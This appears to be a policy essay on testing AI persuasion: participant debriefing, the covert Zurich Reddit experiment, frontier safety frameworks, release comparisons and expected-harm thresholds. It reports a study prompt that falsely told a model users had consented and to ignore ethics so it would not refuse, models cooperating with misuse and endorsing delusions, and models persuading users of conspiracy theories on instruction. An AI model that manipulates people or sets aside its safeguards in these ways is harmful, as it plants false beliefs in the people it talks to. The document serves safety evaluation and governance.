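For a safety test, it is not enough for participants' beliefs to return to where they started. A few weeks after the debriefing, testers should compare participants with people who never heard the falsehood. They should decide beforehand how large a remaining difference they will tolerate. Even a good debriefing fails for some people. If a model persuades 300 of 1,000 participants and the debriefing works for 95% of them, fifteen people go home believing the falsehood, which matters far more if it is about a vaccine than if it is about lighthouse keepers.

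### The covert experiment on Change My View

University of Zurich researchers experimented on users of a Reddit forum without their consent. In April 2025, the forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). For months, the researchers had posted AI-written comments under invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To personalize the comments, they had used a second model to infer each target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

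The researchers replied that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to check that it wasn't harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but considered the subject important enough to justify breaking it.

That defence deserves some weight, because the Zurich design measured whether arguments changed the minds of people who held the view being challenged. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. But OpenAI's test could not measure that change, because it had contractors rate the arguments.

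The defence doesn't cover what the researchers did. They didn't need to claim to be a rape victim to test whether AI arguments persuade people. They could also have asked the moderators for permission. The moderators say they would have refused, but a likely refusal doesn't excuse not asking. In the later field experiment on universal basic income, researchers hid an AI persuader for eight weeks from people using a chatbot built for the study. These participants were less typical of online forum users, but they had at least agreed to be in a study.

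Formal review did little to stop the Zurich study. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging", but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators said the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes an instruction that falsely told the model the users "have provided informed consent".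 The instruction also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, so it was probably meant to prevent refusals.

The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that it had harmed the forum itself, because people who no longer trust that they are talking to humans may stop debating there. Debriefing can't repair this kind of harm, because learning the truth is what made users lose trust.

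The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It also judged the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish, while Reddit announced legal demands. Their draft had already circulated, so its main result still became part of the debate about AI persuasion, even though others lacked the full account they would need to check it.

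In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias say there is "no question" that the experiment was unethical. But they also argue that the public needs experiments on technology, and that researchers should conduct them openly and with care for the people involved.

### Google DeepMind's consented studies

Google DeepMind's participants signed up for a study through crowd-working platforms, but the model's goal was hidden from them. The company's own ethics committee, which independent academics chair, supervised Akbulut and colleagues. At the end, every participant watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a mandatory quiz to check that they understood it.

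Like Clayton and colleagues' button, the quiz keeps participants from clicking past the debriefing without noticing it. The quiz is probably better, because participants have to understand the explanation to answer questions about it. Passing doesn't prove that someone has stopped believing the model's claims, though. A participant could correctly answer that the model was told to favour one supplement and still feel that the supplement would have worked.

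An internal committee also has a conflict of interest, because the company wants both the research and a good reputation. An independent chair reduces this problem. But the university committee that reviewed the Zurich study had no product to sell, and its advice still changed little, so a committee's power to stop or change a study matters at least as much as its independence.

Protecting participants limited what the study could measure. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they looked for small shifts in opinion and spending that might indicate a larger risk. They also suggest that minor harm to individuals could add up to serious harm to a society. That is plausible for voting, where small shifts matter if enough people make them. It is less plausible when a chatbot convinces someone that their family is poisoning them, because slight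 changes in many people's beliefs don't add up to one person's delusion.

### Mild falsehoods and serious ones

An ethics committee will let a model persuade people of something trivial, but developers fear harm from beliefs that change people's lives. It is hard to say whether a test with trivial content overstates or understates that danger.

Testing a model with harmless falsehoods could overstate its capacity to implant harmful ones. Nobody has a reason to doubt or look into a report that lighthouse keepers are on strike, but someone who hears that their medicine is toxic may call a doctor.

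A mild test could also understate a model's capacity to implant harmful beliefs. A frightened person may accept an explanation that a calm one would dismiss, but an ethics committee will not allow a model to frighten people badly, isolate them from friends or exploit a bereavement, so the test excludes some of the strongest tactics. Clayton and colleagues' results also suggest that politically charged falsehoods are harder to correct than harmless ones, so a mild test may make implanted beliefs look reversible when harmful ones would not be.

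Costello and colleagues' data are weak evidence that serious content isn't always harder to plant. They estimated the gap between the effects of arguing for and against each conspiracy theory. The gap was largest, at 38.7 points, for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and smallest, at 18.3, for the less serious claim of a cover-up at the Area 51 military base. But participants had picked theories they were already unsure about, so those who chose September 11 may have been unusually open to it.

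Testers could learn something about a model's ability to plant serious beliefs by varying how serious the false claims are within the permitted range. They might use an invented fact about history, then an invented flaw in a product the participant has just tried, then an invented mistake in the participant's own answers to an earlier task. If the model's success falls steeply as the claims become more personal, mild tests probably overstate its ability to plant serious beliefs. If success holds steady or rises, the developer has more reason to worry. Either trend would be little evidence about claims far outside the permitted range, and the testers should say so when they report the score.

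### Ways of reducing the harm

Invented facts are the safest material, since debriefing seems to work well on harmless falsehoods. But they are probably also the easiest to implant, so a developer who used only invented facts would not be testing the capability that matters. Invented facts can also do harm. A made-up disease can worry people, and a made-up side effect of a real drug could lead someone to stop taking the drug.

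People can consent in advance to being deceived without being told what the deception will be. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. US regulations exempt brief, harmless behavioural studies from full review, but a study that deceives people about its purpose qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to be misled. A tester could also let people rule out topics such as their health or their family.

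Warning participants about misinformation in the consent form will probably do little damage to the results. A warning could make participants suspicious, which would lead the test to understate the model's ability, but in Greene and Murphy's original study a general warning had no effect on what people remembered, believed or planned to do. For the same reason, the warning does little to protect participants, who still need a good debriefing.

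Excluding vulnerable people from a study protects them but weakens the result. Suppose a model shifts the beliefs of 98% of people by 5 points and those of the remaining 2% by 60. The average shift is 6.1 points with everyone included and 5.0 without the susceptible group. The score barely changes, but the data no longer include any of the cases of serious harm. A developer who excludes people with a history of delusions, for instance, should say that the score doesn't apply to them and should not release the model as though it did.

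Screening will also miss many susceptible people. In Costello and colleagues' study, the gap between promoting and correcting a theory was an estimated 39.1 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least movable quarter. The strongest personal predictors were trust in AI and how often people used it, and a medical questionnaire would pick up neither.

A small pilot can show that a debriefing is failing before hundreds of people have gone through it. If 8% of people keep the false belief after debriefing, a pilot with 50 people has only a 1.5% chance of including none of them. If the rate is 1%, that chance is about 60%. A pilot is therefore likely to miss rare failures, so testers also need stopping rules for the main study.

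Independent review is only useful if it binds the researchers. The Zurich case suggests that the committee should be able to refuse a study, that it should review any change to the model's tactics, and that if a study takes place in an existing community, someone from that community should have a say. When a developer runs the study, the reviewers should also see the elicitation instructions, because "a chatbot discusses health" and "a chatbot uses every means to make people fear a treatment" could describe the same experiment.

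Publication creates a further risk because other people could use the most effective instructions from a safety test to manipulate people. Researchers currently share a lot. Costello and colleagues published their prompts and conversations, and Google DeepMind released its test materials. Sharing makes results easier to check, and the tactics so far, such as piling up facts, are already widely known. If testers found a method that worked far better on people in distress, publishing it would be harder to justify. They could instead publish the size of the effect and give the method only to other developers and government testers, who could try to reproduce it.

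### Tests that nobody should run

Some experiments would be indefensible even with all these precautions, such as testing whether a model can convince a person that their child is an impostor or that they committed a crime they have forgotten. The distress alone would violate the American Psychological Association's standard, and the evidence on debriefing comes from studies of far milder beliefs. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* found that people often kept some belief in memories they had retracted years before. Participants would also bear a risk for a small fee while the company gained a product, which is the kind of unfairness the Belmont Report warns against.

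The argument for deceiving participants is that people face the risk anyway if the developer releases the model untested. Users have not consented to a test, nobody debriefs them, and there are far more of them. If a model did serious harm to one user in 10,000, releasing it to ten million people would harm 1,000 of them, while an experiment with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of harming nobody.

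The same figures weaken the argument, because an experiment that usually harms nobody would also usually miss the danger. Exposing participants is worthwhile only if the test is large enough to detect the problem and the developer would act on the result. The developer could also hold back or restrict the model instead of testing it on people or releasing it without that test. The importance of the question alone doesn't justify the experiment, since the Zurich researchers also believed that their question was important.

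For the most serious beliefs, researchers can study people who have already been harmed. With permission, they could examine the chat logs of users who developed delusions, and interview the users and their families. This evidence could show which tactics and situations recur, and testers could then look for those in simulated conversations, with no human participants to deceive. It would not show how often a model causes such beliefs, or whether some of the users would have developed them anyway.

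## From test results to decisions about release

Deceiving participants is hard to justify unless the developer will act on the result. Many AI companies have written safety frameworks that list in advance the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they would take if a model had them. Twelve had published one by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in these frameworks.

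### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's critical capability level for harmful manipulation. The definition is nearly the same in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, April 2026). To reach the level, a model must be able to systematically and substantially change both people's beliefs and their behaviour over the course of its interactions with them. It must be able to do so in high-stakes settings that the company has identified, and enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

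A belief score alone can't show that a model meets this definition, because the definition also requires a change in behaviour. A large effect on people's choice between two sleeping tablets wouldn't be enough either, unless the company considered that choice high-stakes.

Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The company has not published a number for the level or for the alert threshold below it. When it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, readers could see the test results but couldn't check the conclusion without knowing the threshold.

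The alert threshold exists because the company assesses models only at intervals. If a model is just short of the critical level in spring, an improved version might pass it before the next assessment, so the warning has to come early. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts, and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually add safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

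Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking and that Gemini 3 Pro had then solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the existing test. The company had also developed 13 harder and more realistic challenges with an outside partner. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, so the company concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept the safeguards.

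An earlier model had reached the alert threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the one in the revised framework, which the company considered better calibrated to real harm. The company kept its safeguards for weapons too. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is better or just more lenient unless they know both thresholds.

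If a model reaches the critical level itself, the company must add safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. It must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with authority inside the company must accept that argument before general release. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk, 2026) criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

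When deciding what is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well guarded. This is reasonable for a single release, since a propagandist could use one of those models instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

The framework also covers theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove its safeguards. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+. This takes the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The company does not recommend more expensive security because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society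 can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, and applied it only to weapons and to models that could evade human control. Manipulation has no such tier, although it could cost many people their savings or lead them to refuse treatment without the harm approaching a severe scale. In October 2026 Google DeepMind again assessed manipulation for Gemini 4 Argon. Its report on the model has a chapter on misuse safeguards, with separate parts on hacking and weapons but none on manipulation.

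### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: persuasion, hacking, weapons and model autonomy. A medium rating for persuasion meant a model was about as effective as typical human-written material, such as a newspaper article. A critical rating meant it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards.

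These ratings were hard to apply because there was no agreed way to measure what they described. Models that outperform champion debaters are presumably more persuasive than a newspaper article, but no experiment has shown a model coming close to convincing almost anyone.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm has to be either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits the last condition poorly, because public opinion usually changes slowly and can change back. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations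 of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a weaker safeguard than a condition for release. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, and has elsewhere described it as partly a target. The document also covers a model's normal behaviour, not its capability.

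The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is no longer even a "research category". OpenAI uses that label for potentially severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria and for which it is still developing tests. Moving persuasion there would have kept the testing going without committing the company to a limit.

### xAI, Anthropic and Meta

xAI includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous abilities it assesses, but its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 gives no score at which it would withhold a model. The company's overall judgement was that Grok 4.20, with safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations.

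In 2025 neither Anthropic nor Meta had a persuasion threshold in its main safety framework. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons and AI that could speed up AI research, while Meta's covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. According to frontierrisk, Anthropic and OpenAI have since published separate documents to meet their legal obligations in California and the EU. So a company's main framework may no longer cover everything it tests.

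### European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them, according to the experts who led its drafting (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

Companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess until it is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code defines harmful manipulation to include distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so deceiving one senior official could count, as could mass propaganda.

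The code requires a risk threshold but lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies are still working out how to apply it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices regardless of how capable the model is. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic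 situation.

Article 5's ban does not cover a false belief that never affects a decision. It also does not cover a dangerous ability that nobody uses, so a company could comply and still release a model that would help a propagandist.

### The problem with comparing each model with the last

Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at manipulation than earlier models. Outsiders can interpret this finding more easily than the result for the alert threshold, because the threshold is secret. But "no significant increase over the previous model" would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model.

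Suppose that each of four releases is 3 points more persuasive than the one before, so the fourth is 12 points more persuasive than the model that preceded the first. Each study has 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. The table shows the chance of a statistically significant result.

| Release | Increase over previous model | Chance of detecting it | Increase over original model | Chance of detecting it |
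|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 22% | 3 points | 22% |
| 2 | 3 points | 22% | 6 points | 67% |
| 3 | 3 points | 22% | 9 points | 95% |
| 4 | 3 points | 22% | 12 points | Over 99% |

Each release would probably pass a comparison with its predecessor. The chance that all four pass is about 36% (0.78⁴, if each study recruits new people for both models), so at least one warning is more likely than not. But a developer who sees one significant result among four could easily dismiss it as chance.

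xAI's figures for Grok include a real increase of this kind, though not in persuasion. The company measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when an operator's instructions encouraged it. The rate was 16% for Grok 4, 20% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for Grok 4.20, so it doubled over two releases. xAI attributes the latest increase to the model's being better at following instructions.

An unusually bad predecessor can also make a new model look good. Grok 4 endorsed users' delusions in 4% of xAI's tests, Grok 4.1 in 8% and Grok 4.20 in 2%. Grok 4.20's rate is therefore 75% lower than Grok 4.1's but only 50% lower than Grok 4's.

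Comparing every release with the same older model solves both problems. As the table shows, even the small study would almost certainly detect the 12-point increase. Testers need to rerun the older model each time, with new participants and its original instructions. If they find better instructions and use them with both models, the older model also becomes more persuasive, and the gap between the two understates how much the danger has grown.

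Google DeepMind partly follows this approach by comparing each updated model with the last version that had a full assessment. But it looks mainly at characteristics such as size and general benchmark scores, and size, at least, has proved a poor guide to persuasion. The EU code also lets companies skip independent outside testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. If the reference changes with every release, small increases could add up there too.

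Even with a fixed reference, a developer could pass by running a study too small to detect an effect. To prevent that, the model should pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below a limit chosen beforehand, say 3 points.

Small studies would make it harder for the developer to pass, not easier. With 200 people per group, the interval extends 4.9 points on either side of the estimate. Even a model that scored the same as the reference would fail, because its true effect could be 4.9 points higher. If the new model is no more persuasive than the reference, the study needs about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing it.

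Google DeepMind already treats its critical levels similarly, adding safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached one. The same principle would work for increases in persuasion, as long as the 3-point limit covered the total increase since the reference model. A limit of 3 points per release would still allow four releases in a row to add 2 points each.

### Basing a threshold on expected harm

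The 3-point limit is arbitrary. A better one would come from an estimate of how much harm a given effect would cause:

*people reached × net share who adopt the belief × share who keep it × share who act on it × harm per act*

Suppose someone uses a model to spread the false claim that a common medicine is dangerous. All the numbers here are invented. The model talks to a million patients, and 10% of them adopt the belief who would not have done so otherwise. Half of those still hold it when they next need the medicine, and 2% of that half stop taking it:

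1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1,000 people

If one in 100 of them ends up in hospital, the campaign causes ten hospital admissions.

A developer can also run the calculation backwards to get a threshold. If it decides that no more than 500 people should stop taking the medicine, the net share who adopt the belief has to stay below 5%:

500 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.05

The test result of 10% is above this limit, so the developer would have to respond. The calculation uses a net share of people, which a developer who publishes only odds ratios has not provided.

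The next table varies one term at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are also invented.

| Term | Starting value | Plausible range | People who stop taking the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 100,000 to 10,000,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Net share who adopt the belief | 10% | 7% to 13% | 700 to 1,300 |
| Share who keep it | 50% | 15% to 60% | 300 to 1,200 |
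| Share who act on it | 2% | 0.02% to 10% | 10 to 5,000 |

A capability test measures the net share of people who adopt the belief, which is the least uncertain term. If 15% of people believe the claim after talking to the model and 5% believe it without the model, testing about 750 people per group would give the range in the table. Retention is less certain, but its range roughly matches what follow-up studies found after ten months and after three weeks.

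Some attackers reach far more people than others, but a company can estimate the number from how people use its products and limit it by closing accounts.

The share who act is the least certain term, because experiments can measure only harmless actions such as signing a petition. Across the range in the table, the threshold could be anything from 1% to 500%. No model can persuade more than 100% of people, so a threshold above that would never stop a release. A developer could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing the share who act, so it should publish its assumption and let outside experts set or challenge it.

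Each share must also be a share of the people left after the previous step. For instance, the 2% must be a share of the people who still believe the claim, not of everyone who talked to the model. Confusing the two would put the result off by a factor of 20, because only 5% of the original million still hold the belief.

Harm per act can also vary. If 1,000 voters switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, the gap between the two changes by 2,000 votes. That reverses a result decided by 1,500 votes but not one decided by 500,000. For elections, developers would need to estimate the chance that a campaign changes the result, instead of assuming that each switched vote does a fixed amount of harm.

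The formula works out differently for targeted attacks, where harm per act can matter more than reach. Suppose a model contacts 200 maintainers of widely used software, and 3% accept malicious code. Only six people act, but each mistake could affect millions of computers. A test based on the average member of the public may also be a poor guide to how these maintainers would respond.

### Matching the response to the result

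A developer can use a single limit to decide whether it has to act, but the details of the result should determine how. The table pairs some possible results with responses.

| Result | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is below the limit, but the confidence interval extends above it | More testing | Takes time and exposes more participants |
| The model is persuasive mainly when it invents facts | A truth constraint | Doesn't bind people who write their own instructions |
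| The model is persuasive when told to manipulate but seldom tries otherwise | Monitoring, identity checks and account bans | Misses campaigns that look like ordinary use |
| The effect grows over repeated sessions | Limits on memory or on the model's persona | May remove features that help users |
| The effect stays above the limit despite safeguards | Restricted release or delay | Other companies may release similar models |

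More testing is the right response to an unclear result, but the developer should set a deadline and decide beforehand what it will do if the result remains unclear. Otherwise it can keep testing after release while users face the risk.

Monitoring works better against deliberate misuse than a truth constraint, because investigators can look across many conversations. One user arguing that a medicine is dangerous may be writing an essay, but 5,000 new accounts making the same argument to different people are probably part of a campaign. An attacker who spreads the work across unrelated accounts would be harder to spot.

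A company needs more evidence before it limits memory and personas generally. So far the evidence is slightly stronger for limiting friendly personas than for limiting memory, because friendly personas seemed to strengthen the belief that AI is conscious. If a dose study found that a persona made false beliefs grow, the company could remove only that persona.

Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This shows that a company will sometimes postpone a public release, though a manipulation result may not have been the reason. A delay reduces risk only if the company uses the time to improve safeguards or let others prepare.

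None of these safeguards is dependable once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can remove refusals and run the model without monitoring. For an open model, the relevant result is therefore the effect without safeguards. The developer has to decide before release because it can't recall the copies. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to publish the weights of a model above a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

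For a closed model, developers should test again after adding safeguards and have someone try to bypass them. The increase in Grok's cooperation with misuse shows that a model may behave well under normal instructions but still help an operator who writes harmful ones.

### Capability threshold or usage policy

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both think their strictest precautions are poorly suited to the harm from persuasion. OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its framework, while Google DeepMind has kept a threshold for it, paired with moderate security.

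Persuasion is harder to separate from useful abilities than bomb-making is. The models that promoted conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments were also good at correcting them, and making a model worse at explaining or answering objections would weaken both abilities. It therefore makes sense to regulate what people do with persuasion. Election law, platform rules against fake accounts and corrections from trusted sources apply to human propagandists as well as to models from any company. These defences make it harder to get people's attention, which seems to be the hardest step for propagandists.

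A threshold also requires a number that nobody can currently justify well. Because the share of people who act on a changed belief is so uncertain, a precise limit on belief change might give a false impression of rigour. It could even discourage a company from testing, if a bad score created an obligation that the company could avoid by not testing.

Usage policies, on the other hand, work only as well as they are enforced. In August 2025 Kowal and colleagues found that four leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, almost always tried to persuade a simulated user of conspiracy theories when told to. A company also can't enforce its rules on someone who steals the weights or uses another company's open model. And if a company waits until misuse is obvious before deciding what is unacceptable, it will have to decide when it has the most to lose by withdrawing the model.

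Society also needs these tests to defend itself, because slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody notices that models are becoming more persuasive. Schools, election officials and platforms will have to infer this from damage that has already happened if companies stop testing for it.

The best argument for a threshold therefore supports a modest one. Companies can't yet set a reliable limit on expected harm, but they can publish the total increase in persuasiveness since a fixed older model, commit to a study large enough to rule out a big increase, and specify what they will do if the study can't rule one out. This would leave most persuasion to usage policies and social defences. It would also identify a far more persuasive model before a propagandist does, which usage policies can't do.
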